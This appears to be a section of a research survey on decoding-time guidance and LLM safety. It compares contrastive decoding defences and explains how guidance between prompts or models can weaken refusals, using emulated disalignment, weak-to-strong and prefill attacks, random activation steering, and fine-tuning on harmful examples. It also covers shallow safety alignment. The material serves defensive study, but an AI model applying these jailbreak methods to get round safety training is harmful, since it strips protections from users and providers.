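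Most messages to a model are harmless, so a defence that acts on all of them can make many good responses worse. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *CARE*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave an unsafe system prompt to an "uncensored" version of the model, retrained to stop refusing, and subtracted its logits from the original model's. At full strength, this reduced the share of harmful responses from 12.3% to 6.6%. But the quality of responses that had needed no correction, measured by how often a judge preferred them to GPT-4o's, fell from 64.5 to nearly zero.

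That collapse happened partly because Hu and colleagues set the contrast so high. They use the same form of subtraction as ROSE, and their highest setting, *a* = 1, ranks tokens by the difference alone, with no plausibility cutoff. The same combination favoured "NetMessage". The near-zero score is therefore a poor guide to results at moderate strengths. But even this extreme setting removed only about half of the harmful responses.

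Hu and colleagues' solution is to apply the contrast only when a separate guard model finds something unsafe. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user while the guard checks them. If they are unsafe, the system deletes them and rewrites them with the contrast switched on, up to five times. With the same full-strength contrast, harmful responses fell further, to 4.6%, and quality recovered to 49.6.

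They got a slightly better result without any contrast, by having the model write a short criticism of its own unsafe text and then continue from there. The harmful share was 4.5% and quality was 56.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the guard model and the chance to start again, and the choice of correction matters less.

SafeInfer, Banerjee and colleagues' own method, tries to limit the damage with a different kind of contrast. It first steers the model's activations with a vector derived from safe answers to harmful questions. It then compares the steered model with a copy trained on about a hundred harmful answers, and penalizes tokens that the harmful copy favors. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for Llama 2 fell from 20% to 2.7%, while reported over-refusal rose only from 18% to 20%. Mistral-7B's attack success rate on the same requests fell from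 65% to 22%, still much higher than Llama 2's.

The contrast accounted for nearly all of the protection on Llama 2. With the contrast alone, the success rate on those requests was 1.9%, slightly lower than with both parts. The steering vector alone left it at 14.6%, and on a set of technology-related requests it made the model slightly less safe than it was with no defence.

A defender can also use a separate model to decide whether to make refusal more or less likely. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to models that read images as well as text, for which a question about practising a golf swing may be harmless in a park and dangerous in a crowded office. The separate model judges the picture and question together. For roughly the first five tokens, the decoder then raises the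 logits of refusal words if the verdict is "unsafe" and lowers them if it is "safe". A wrong verdict of "safe" would therefore suppress a refusal that the model might otherwise have given.

### Negative guidance in pictures and text

In image generation, negative guidance replaces the estimate made without a label with an estimate for an unwanted description. At each step, the generator moves away from what it would draw for, say, "graphic violence" and towards what the user asked for. An operator can add such a description to every request, so the defence acts while the image is forming, whereas a filter checks the finished image. The defence can only steer away from things the model associates with those words, and strengthening it causes the same problems that Ho and Salimans found with strong guidance, such as oversaturated colours. Anyone who runs the generator on their own computer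 can also delete the negative description.

Smirnov (2024), in *Classifier-free guidance in LLMs Safety*, applied guidance to a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to stop it from revealing personal data. The method contrasted an instruction not to share such data with an instruction to share it. On 50 test samples, further training had already cut the number of leaked items from 246 to 12. Guidance reduced it to 5 at α = 1 and to 1 at α = 2, with little change in general ability.

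Strong guidance also damaged the text. When asked for its name, the model replied in broken grammar that the user was "an interface to provide language understanding". Smirnov traced the damage to dividing one tiny probability by another, and fixed it by subtracting probabilities instead of logits, as SafeDecoding does. A token that is very unlikely under both prompts then gets almost no boost.

The revised method reduced leaks by eight on both sets, from 11 to 3 on the original 50 samples and from 27 to 19 on a set of 150. If the larger set includes the smaller one, as seems likely, guidance did not change the total number of leaks on the other 100 samples.

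### Protection that depends on who runs the model

None of these decoding defences changes the weights of the model it protects. If someone sets the strength to zero, stops loading SafeDecoding's expert or removes ROSE's reverse prompt, the original model is restored exactly. This follows directly from the formula. The defences would therefore protect an open-weight model run at home only if the user chose to use them.

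Providers benefit from being able to switch a defence on and off. Si and colleagues point out that a provider can respond to a new jailbreak without retraining, test the change on some of its traffic and withdraw it if it causes trouble. It can also apply stricter settings to one customer than to another, so a school's homework assistant could refuse more requests than a crime-fiction tool running on the same model. But if a provider let customers change the setting themselves, they could also turn the defence off.

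Controlling the decoding doesn't stop an attacker from changing the prompt. Si and colleagues measured how well jailbreaks written in advance carried over to their test models. An attacker who could keep revising a prompt against the defended model might succeed more often. Xu and colleagues expect attackers to design prompts specifically against SafeDecoding, and propose randomly varying its strength and the number of tokens it protects to make this harder.

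Some of the defences also require a harmful model that has to be kept from attackers. SafeInfer steers away from the outputs of a model trained to give harmful answers, while the weak-to-strong attack steers towards those of a small model of the same kind. A provider that keeps such a model on its own servers has to guard it as carefully as its other weights. A provider that publishes it with the defence gives attackers one of the two models they need for a contrast pair.

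To keep a downloaded model protected, a defender has to put the protection into its weights. Si and colleagues suggest training on the refusals these methods produce, and Mu and colleagues' results suggest that training can achieve more than guidance. But someone with the resulting model's weights could try to reverse its safety training through decoding, as Zhao and colleagues did with Llama 2.

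## Does guidance amplify the instruction or the refusal?

When a harmful request follows a permissive system prompt, the system prompt makes the reply more likely to begin with "Sure", and the request makes it more likely to begin with "Sorry". Guidance can strengthen either effect, depending on what differs between the two sides of the contrast pair.

### What α multiplies

Take one token that would begin an answer and one that would begin a refusal. The gap between their logits is the log-odds of complying, *L*. It is positive when the model is more likely to comply and negative when it is more likely to refuse. Let $L_1$ be the log-odds under the first condition, usually the one with the prompt, and $L_2$ the log-odds under the second. Applying the shared formula to both tokens and subtracting gives

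$$L_{\text{guided}} = L_1 + \alpha\,(L_1 - L_2)$$

The term in brackets is the change the prompt produced, so the guided log-odds are the prompted log-odds plus α times that change. If the prompt changed nothing, the bracket is zero and guidance has no effect at any strength. If the prompt made refusal more likely, the bracket is negative and guidance makes refusal more likely still.

The formula also gives the guidance strength α needed to overturn a refusal. Suppose the prompt has reduced the refusal token's lead over the answer token without eliminating it. The answer token overtakes it once α exceeds the remaining lead divided by the amount the prompt removed. If the prompt removed half of the original lead, α must exceed 1, and if it removed a tenth, α must exceed 9. Dong and colleagues stopped at α = 2 in their main comparison. At that strength, guidance can put the answer token ahead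 only if the prompt alone removed more than a third of the lead.

This supports their claim that guidance amplifies existing signals, though those signals may not be visible in text produced by ordinary decoding. The formula covers only two tokens at one position, but refusals can begin in many ways.

### Two contrast pairs, two outcomes

The probabilities below are invented, and the last row treats all other openings as a single token. In the first pair, only one side includes the harmful request. In the second, both sides include it and only the system prompt differs.

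| First token | Without the request | With the request | Guided, α = 1 | Default system prompt | Custom system prompt | Guided, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 5% | 90% | 99.9% | 95% | 70% | 13.9% |
| "Sure" | 35% | 5% | 0.04% | 2% | 25% | 83.9% |
| Other | 60% | 5% | 0.03% | 3% | 5% | 2.2% |

With the first pair, guidance makes refusal almost certain. The request's main effect on the first word is to make "Sorry" more likely, and guidance amplifies that effect. Sanchez and colleagues used a contrast of this kind in their benchmark tests, where the unprompted side kept only the last token of the prompt. Applying it to a safety-trained model with a harmful request would probably produce more refusals.

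With the second pair, refusal falls from 70% to about 14%. "Sorry" is 47.5 times as likely as "Sure" under the default prompt but only 2.8 times as likely under the custom prompt, so the custom prompt divides the odds of refusing by about 17. At α = 1, guidance divides them by 17 again, which makes "Sure" six times as likely as "Sorry". "Sure" becomes the more likely token once α exceeds about 0.36. Because the request appears on both sides of the comparison, it affects the difference only through its interaction with the system prompt.

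System prompt strength uses this second kind of pair, as the company in the crime story would. But the outcome depends on the model. If the poisoner persona had made the model suspicious and raised "Sorry" from 95% to 98%, the same arithmetic would have raised "Sorry" further. ROSE's harmful prompt may have had that effect on two Llama 3.1 models. Whether a prompt makes refusal more or less likely has to be measured for each model and prompt, and few experiments have done so.

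### Two prompts in a base model

The closest published test of the second pair is a baseline in the emulated disalignment experiments. Zhou and colleagues left out the safety-trained model and contrasted a malicious system prompt with a benign one in the base model, using the same query for both prompts. The table compares this baseline with ordinary decoding from the malicious prompt. As before, each figure is the percentage of responses judged harmful, averaged over harmful and harmless queries and both classifiers.

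| Base model | Malicious prompt, ordinary decoding | Malicious prompt contrasted with benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| Llama-2 | 21.3 | 28.0 |
| Mistral | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| Alpaca | 27.4 | 47.5 |

Guidance amplified a harmful instruction in all four models, though barely in Mistral. On harmful queries alone, Llama-2's rate rose from about 32% to 38% and Alpaca's from 42% to 59%. Harmless queries accounted for slightly more than half of the overall rise in both models, as they had for Llama-2 with the full method. Part of what guidance amplified was therefore the malicious prompt's hostile tone. Alpaca's larger increase is hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues used a much higher strength for that family than for the others.

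None of this shows an instruction overriding safety training, because Llama-1, Llama-2 and Mistral were base models. Alpaca is a possible exception. It had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 demonstrations, some of which may have contained refusals, but its developers added no safety guardrails. Zhou and colleagues tested the malicious prompt on safety-trained models only under ordinary decoding, and didn't report how often those models gave harmful answers under the default prompts, so we can't tell whether the malicious prompt made them more or less willing to answer.

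The benign prompt seems to limit how well a two-prompt contrast works in a base model, apparently because a base model told to be harmless doesn't imitate a safety-trained one closely enough. Zhou and colleagues added five examples of harmful questions and safe answers, written by GPT-4, to the benign prompt. This raised the harmful rate only slightly, and it stayed far below the rate they got by using a safety-trained model for the benign side.

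Sanchez and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had not tested guidance with "prompts aimed at overriding alignment" and could not call it risk-free. They could have gotten a first answer by changing only the prompts in their chatbot experiment.

### Moving away from a safety prompt

Research on over-refusal tests this more directly, because it contrasts two prompts in models that have safety training. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang et al., 2024) introduced Self-CD, which runs a chat model with and without a system prompt that stresses safety, then moves the output away from the version with the prompt. In the shared formula, $z_1$ comes from the model without the safety prompt and $z_2$ from the model with it. If the safety prompt makes refusal more likely, guidance reduces the likelihood of refusal below what it would be without the prompt.

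Self-CD was tested on eight models from 2023 using XSTest's harmless prompts, with GPT-4 judging which responses were refusals. On average, the models refused 37% of the prompts with the safety prompt, about 21% without it and 4.8% with Self-CD. Roughly half of the total drop therefore came from leaving out the safety prompt, which requires no guidance, and the rest came from the contrast. Llama-2-7B's refusals fell from 38% at a contrast strength (α) of 0 to 10% at the best strength, then rose to 17% at the highest strength tested. The gains from guidance reversed in a similar way on other tasks.

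Shi and colleagues observed that Self-CD worked best on models whose refusal rates changed most when they added the safety prompt. The three Llama 2 models fit this pattern, but InternLM-7B does not. The safety prompt raised its refusal rate only from 39.2% to 44.8%, the smallest change of any model, yet Self-CD cut it to 2.0%. This is consistent with the log-odds formula, because a refusal rate doesn't measure how far a prompt has moved the log-odds.

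Shi and colleagues also compared the safety of answers with and without Self-CD on two sets of hazardous questions, one of them the unsafe half of XSTest, and found it nearly equal. In *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), Qi, Lyu and colleagues tested Self-CD on three newer safety-trained models and more datasets, and found that it made the models less safe. They measured refusals with WildGuard, a trained classifier. Each cell gives the percentage of malicious requests refused under ordinary decoding and with Self-CD.

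| Model | XSTest, unsafe half | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100, 98.0 | 98.9, 91.5 | 99, 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 99.5, 99.0 | 99.6, 94.6 | 100, 90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5, 98.5 | 99.8, 93.7 | 99, 88 |

Refusal rates fell by an average of five to eight percentage points across the three datasets. The drop was smallest on XSTest, the dataset Shi and colleagues used, so they could easily have missed it. On JailbreakBench, a model that had refused all or nearly all requests now failed to refuse 10% to 15% of them.

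Guidance between two prompts can therefore override some refusals in safety-trained models without a second model, retraining, or a prompt that asks for anything harmful. However, some of the answers that replaced refusals may have been poor rather than dangerous. With Self-CD, GPT-4's average rating of the models' responses on ordinary tasks fell from 4.75 to 3.63 out of 5 for helpfulness and from 3.88 to 2.74 for depth.

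### The same contrast in both directions

Qi and colleagues also tested reversing the direction. They replaced the safety prompt with one that simply tells the model to refuse, and measured how that prompt changed the next-token probabilities. They then added or subtracted this difference at every step. Their arithmetic differs somewhat from the shared formula because they turn the difference into probabilities before adding it. The results below are averaged over the three models.

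| | Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Difference added | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Difference subtracted | 14.8% | 97.5% |

Subtracting the difference halved the refusals of harmless requests but removed only about 2% of the refusals of malicious ones. We would expect this if the model favors refusal over compliance much more strongly when a request is malicious. The prompt may also have had less effect on responses to malicious requests, since a refusal that is already almost certain can't become much more likely.

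At each step, Qi and colleagues' own method either adds or subtracts the difference between the model's predictions with and without a refusal prompt. It adds the difference if the token favoured by the refusal prompt is already near the top without that prompt and the model is confident enough. Otherwise it subtracts the difference. This reduced refusals of harmless requests to 19.2% while leaving refusals of malicious ones at 99.6%, so a provider can use one contrast pair to amplify or weaken a refusal, depending on the request.

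One of their examples shows how much the choice of prompt matters. When asked how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, Qwen3-8B began with "I", "As" or "It" 97.6% of the time, and its generated reply was a refusal. "Kill" and "Sure", which would have begun an answer, had a combined probability of 1.3%. Subtracting the effect of the refusal prompt raised that probability to nearly 100%. Doing the same with a prompt that asked the model to balance helpfulness and safety raised it to 86%.

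It also rose to 37% when the prompt asked the model to put helpfulness ahead of safety. Moving away from such a prompt ought to produce more refusals, if anything. Perhaps any mention of safety makes this model more cautious, or perhaps the subtraction weakens the most likely tokens whatever the prompt asks for. This example doesn't show which explanation is right, but if the second is, some refusals disappear because the subtraction disturbs decoding rather than because guidance amplified an instruction.

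### Strengthening a harmful instruction inside the network

The same ambiguity affects the best evidence on strengthening an instruction to comply. Guardieiro and colleagues included jailbreaking among the tasks for their attention method, which increases the weight a model gives to an instruction. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is safety-trained. The jailbreak succeeded 0.6% of the time with no instruction, 0% with the instruction alone, and 59% with the instruction boosted.

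The instruction did not change the success rate until the researchers amplified it. This is consistent with the log-odds formula, because the instruction may have reduced the refusal's lead without eliminating it. A change in attention also passes through the rest of the network, so its effect on the logits needn't be proportional to the instruction's original effect. For the same reason, we can't infer from the 59% success rate what guidance would achieve with the same instruction. Two other methods that direct attention towards the instruction succeeded 0% and 2.5% of the time.

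A comparison method that ignored the instruction did better than all of them. Among several kinds of activation steering, Guardieiro and colleagues tried adding a random vector to the model's internal state, which broke refusals 82.5% of the time. On tasks that asked the model to express an emotion, random vectors succeeded only 3% of the time. Expressing sadness requires a particular change to the model, but almost any large enough disturbance may stop a refusal. The researchers chose settings that kept average fluency acceptable on a separate set of examples, so the successes were probably not all gibberish. Still, a high success rate for a boosted jailbreak instruction is weak evidence that the instruction's content mattered.

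The effect of such interventions also varies between model generations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested ways to reduce unnecessary refusals in four Llama models by identifying the words that triggered them, then either rephrasing the request or steering attention. Both approaches made the models answer more unsafe requests as well as more harmless ones. The increase in unsafe answers was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B than for earlier models.

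### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested the crime-story case. A test would need a safety-trained model, a custom system prompt that favours answering, a default prompt for contrast, the same harmful request under both prompts, and a measure of harmful answers as α rises. Researchers have tried Self-CD on safety-trained models, but it steers the output away from a prompt that encourages refusal. Strengthening a persona might work better or worse.

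A good experiment would start by recording the log-odds of complying under each system prompt, before applying any guidance. For each request, the formula predicts whether guidance should make complying more or less likely, and roughly how strong it would need to be to change the first word. Researchers could check those predictions one request at a time, instead of comparing averages that combine requests with large and small leads.

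It would also need a control pair whose prompts differ in something irrelevant, such as the weather in the story, with the strength adjusted so that the logits move about as far overall as they do with the persona pair. If refusals disappeared just as often with the control, the persona wouldn't be the cause. A pair in which only one prompt contains the request would test the other half of the prediction, that guidance can also make refusals more frequent.

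The researchers should score refusals and harmful answers separately, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) did, and check for incoherent text. They should also make the same number of attempts per request at each guidance strength. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that changing the decoding settings could jailbreak Llama 2 chat models. It attributed most of the apparent gain to taking the best of many varied samples rather than to the settings themselves.

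Much of this could be done without producing anything dangerous. A suitable first subject would be the Llama model that other researchers trained to refuse maths problems, with a system prompt telling it that it is a maths tutor. If guidance made the model solve the problems, that would show that guidance can amplify an instruction past a trained refusal, though only a narrow refusal.

If success rose only on requests where the prompt had already reduced the refusal's lead, and at about the predicted strengths, guidance would be amplifying the instruction as Dong and colleagues describe. An operator could then estimate a system prompt's risk by measuring its effect on refusals at α = 0. If the model also stopped refusing where the prompt had no effect, or did so just as often with the irrelevant control, operators could not detect the risk by inspecting the system prompt and would have to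 test each model at the strength they planned to use.

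## How much safety training depends on the first words of a reply

The log-odds formula covers only the choice between a token that would begin an answer and one that would begin a refusal, so how much guidance can achieve also depends on what the model does next. In the made-up example with two system prompts, guidance raised the chance of opening with "Sure" from 25% to 84%. If the model finishes nine in ten of the harmful answers it begins, its rate of completed harmful answers rises from about 23% to 76%. If it finishes only one in ten, the rate rises from 2.5% to 8%, and guidance would have to keep overcoming new refusals later in the reply to raise it further.

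### Where safe and unsafe models differ

Researchers usually compare two models' next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The formula takes the log of the ratio between each token's two probabilities, then averages these logs, giving more weight to tokens that are likely under *P*. In the three-token example, where safety training raised "Sorry" from 21% to 84%, the divergence of the safety-trained model from its base is 0.91. If two models had only two possible tokens and gave the first one probabilities of 90% and 88%, the divergence would be 0.002. Guidance multiplies the same log-ratios, so at moderate strength, contrasting two models has little effect at positions where their divergence is close to zero.

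Zhao and colleagues measured the divergence between Llama-2-7B-Chat and a copy they had retrained to answer harmful requests. They gave both models the same question and partial reply, and averaged the results over 500 samples. The models differed most at the start of the reply and became more alike as it got longer. More than half of their ten most likely tokens were the same, and this overlap also grew with the length of the reply. This is why the weak-to-strong attack could rely on the large model for most of the reply.

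Some of that convergence may have nothing to do with safety. Later words are usually easier to predict than opening ones, so the divergence between almost any two competent models would probably shrink as a reply goes on. Zhao and colleagues also found that the unsafe 7B model differed more from Llama-2-13B-Chat than from the 7B chat model. They took this as a sign that the larger model resists harmful requests better, but the unsafe model was a retrained copy of the 7B chat model, so we would expect those two to be closer anyway.

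Forcing the first word of a reply doesn't always get past safety training. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which making Llama 2 begin with "Sure" succeeded only 33% of the time.

### Shallow safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety training shallow when it mainly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a 7B Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

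Starting a reply with a refusal phrase makes harmful content much less likely, even without safety training. When Qi and colleagues started base models' replies this way, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2-7B, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to help, and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making the model likely to start with such a phrase.

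When a reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate rose to 57%. The model would almost never have written those openings itself. But it still avoided harm in close to half of the cases, so its safety training affected at least somewhat more than the opening of a reply.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training depends so much on the first words of a reply. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer. And when developers train a model by rewarding its own replies, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

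Their strongest causal evidence comes from retraining. Tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated this with a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens' probabilities and a much weaker one for the rest, the rate rose only to 4.6%. Still, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that such results come from selected models and don't establish that later training changes only a model's style.

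### Training models to turn back

If models fail because they never practise recovering from a harmful opening, developers can train them to do so. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then broke off into a refusal. The success rate for forty-token harmful openings fell from 57% to 4.5%. On the same set of requests, the success rate of an attack that tries many sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's score on a general helpfulness test dropped by about two points. Retraining on harmful data could still break the model's safeguards. Prateek Mittal, a co-author, said in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper training is necessary for robust defences but not sufficient.

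*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why ordinary training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. When a model learns from an example reply, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 5%, this difference is 0.95. After "Sorry, I cannot", the model may give the next word of the refusal 95%, which makes the difference only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of every later token, training leaves the later positions almost unchanged.

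Real models are less certain of the next token than the proof assumes. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around one half. At that level, training would still have a substantial effect on later tokens. The proof probably explains why training has less effect later in a reply, but not why the effect would be close to zero.

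Lyu and colleagues also tested attacks in which harmful text appears partway through a refusal. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat after each of three kinds of further training, with harmful passages 25 to 100 tokens long.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Refusals that follow a harmful opening | 4–21% | 18–34% |
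| Refusals that follow harmful text at any point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The middle row is Qi and colleagues' method. It helped most at the start of the reply, where the model had been trained to recover, and less further in. Training on interruptions at any point largely closed that gap, though on Gemma-2-9B it protected the start somewhat less than Qi and colleagues' method did. Models seem to learn to recover mostly in the situations they were trained on. This matters for guidance, which acts at every token and can divert a reply at any point.

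Newer training methods affect tokens later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training, up from 3.3 with standard preference training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to harmful requests and low in replies to ordinary ones.

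Such training should make it harder for guidance between two prompts to succeed with a brief push at the start. Its effect on contrasts between two models is less clear, because emulated disalignment and the weak-to-strong method can exploit a difference that stays large throughout the reply at every position. We can't tell from the divergence alone whether this would outweigh the added resistance.

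### Penalizing what the base model prefers

The same difference can also strengthen safety late in a reply. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, trace the weakness to "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the base model considers more likely than the safety-trained model does. They count these tokens as a sign that safety training is incomplete. During decoding, they subtract a penalty from each one, equal to α times the amount by which the base model's logit exceeds the safety-trained model's:

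$$z_{\text{trained}} - \alpha\,(z_{\text{base}} - z_{\text{trained}}) = z_{\text{trained}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{trained}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

This applies the shared formula only to the tokens that the base model favours, with the safety-trained model first and its base second. Emulated disalignment uses the same kind of pair in the opposite order.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty cut the success rate of attacks that begin the reply with harmful text from 47.5% to 0.2%, though the openings tested were only four tokens long. Without the penalty, the model's divergence from its base fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to 0.5 later on; with it, the divergence fell from 10 to 6 by the end. Most scores on nine general benchmarks moved by less than two points, but one on toxic language fell from 53.3 to 48.6. The benchmarks mainly use multiple-choice or short-answer questions, so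 they would mostly miss any damage to longer text, and none of them measures over-refusal.

The result is good evidence that amplifying the effect of training can make a model recover from a bad start, but weaker evidence that training was left unfinished. Probabilities add up to one, so whenever two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the trained model does. Finding such tokens therefore shows only that the models differ. In harmful contexts, Bach and colleagues counted about 45 of these tokens at the first positions and 35 later, so the supposed sign of incomplete training was most common where training had changed the model most. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The counts also came from comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which belongs to a slightly earlier release, so some of the difference may not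 come from safety training.

Running the base model alongside the safety-trained one takes a lot of compute, so Bach and colleagues later built the penalty into training instead. They report that this reduced attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

### Refusals that all begin alike

Howard and colleagues use the uniform wording of refusals to recognize them and protect them from random sampling. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, first generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of known refusal openings. If the text keeps matching, the decoder returns the greedy refusal. Otherwise, it discards those tokens and samples a reply at high temperature as usual. Across seven models, this raised the share of refusals that survived at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3% and added only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts.

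The check can be so short because refusals often begin the same way. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful requests, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". The wording varied more elsewhere. Across all three datasets that Howard and colleagues used, the check missed 20% of this model's refusals, compared with 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

A model that usually refuses in the same words can still refuse without them. At temperature 2, 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples departed from the usual opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. Yet around 93% of the model's samples on the same benchmark were refusals, so most of the replies without a known refusal opening seem to have refused in some other way. Random sampling is a mild test, though, because it moves a reply in no particular direction, whereas guidance would push towards an answer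 each time.

Whether a model refuses may be determined before it writes anything. In all seven models, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. But many of the prompts were harmless, so a classifier that only recognized harmful requests would also have scored well. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) separates recognizing harm from refusing in a medical model. Signs of concern about safety appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it refused, and also in the six harmful requests it answered. Clear signs of refusal appeared in only 5 of the 14 during reading but in all 14 once the model was writing. With so few cases, this only suggests that the opening tokens matter even when the model has recognized the harm.

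That recognition seems to persist deep into a harmful reply, according to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025). The signal of harm is easiest to read when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and is much weaker in the words the model has just written. A model that continues a harmful answer may therefore have the information it needs to stop but make little use of it.

### Models that reason before answering

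Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the first words of the answer are no longer the first words the model produces. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point at which four open-weight models decide whether to refuse. They gave each model 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, generated five chains of reasoning per request, and sampled five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains. The reasoning therefore influences whether the model refuses, and the prompt alone doesn't always determine it.

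To find where in the reasoning this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 requests whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. They cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence and let the model finish it ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often decided the outcome. In one case, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became clear gradually over the whole chain.

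Training could explain this difference between the two models. DeepSeek's small model learned by imitating the reasoning of a larger one, with no documented safety training of its own, while OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about its safety policies. GPT-OSS-20B may therefore have learned to evaluate requests, while the DeepSeek model learned only to produce text that resembles an evaluation. But the models also differ in size, and Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the contrast to training alone.

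Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, also found that the start of the reasoning strongly affects safety in three distilled DeepSeek models. While these models read a harmful request, their internal signal for refusal resembled that of ordinary chat models, but it dropped at the first token they wrote, typically "Okay" or "Alright". Starting the reasoning with one safety-related word instead cut the rate of harmful replies from 49% to 20% in the 7B model and from 37% to 4% in the 8B model. A small change at the start can evidently be enough to alter the reply, at least towards safety. A learned version of that token lowered the rates further, to 5% and 2%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13% to 37% in the 7B model and from 5% to 12% in the 8B model.

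*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) puts the weak point elsewhere. It reports that poorly trained reasoning models keep a strong refusal signal through most of their reasoning but lose it just before the answer. Better trained ones, including Qwen3's reasoning models, show little or no drop. These papers measure the signal differently, so both patterns could be real.

An early intervention can also keep affecting a reply through the model's written reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to weaken refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the model had to keep its original reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning while the steering was on. About half of that effect remained when they switched the steering off but kept the new reasoning. Guidance applied during the reasoning might similarly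 change the text in a way that the model then follows without further guidance.

A safety decision made early in a reply isn't necessarily fragile. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) proposes training models to make this decision before they start reasoning, and reports that they refused many harmful requests and relatively few harmless ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also keeps the decision near the start, but replaces the stock refusal phrase with an explicit assessment and a decision. Changing that decision by hand still made the reply safer or less safe, although training had made the rest of the reply more resistant.

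### What a test on current models would need to show

Zhao and colleagues took all their measurements, and Qi and colleagues took most of theirs, on Llama 2 and early Gemma models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Lyu and colleagues used somewhat newer models of similar size, as did Bach and colleagues. Howard and colleagues included several models from 2026, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but the figure of 87 out of 91 comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model.

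The weakness persists in newer models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found it in all 50 open-weight models tested, including very large ones, though some reasoning models were less vulnerable. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026), however, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted attacks that worked on another of the three models tested.

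Both papers fixed the beginning of the reply or the reasoning, and most of the divergence measurements compared two models, but the company in the crime story would contrast two system prompts on one model. A persona affects the wording of every sentence, so its influence might last well past the opening. Guidance would then keep affecting the model's word choices throughout the reply. That could stop the model from reverting to its safety-trained behavior, but it would also give strong guidance more chances to damage the text.

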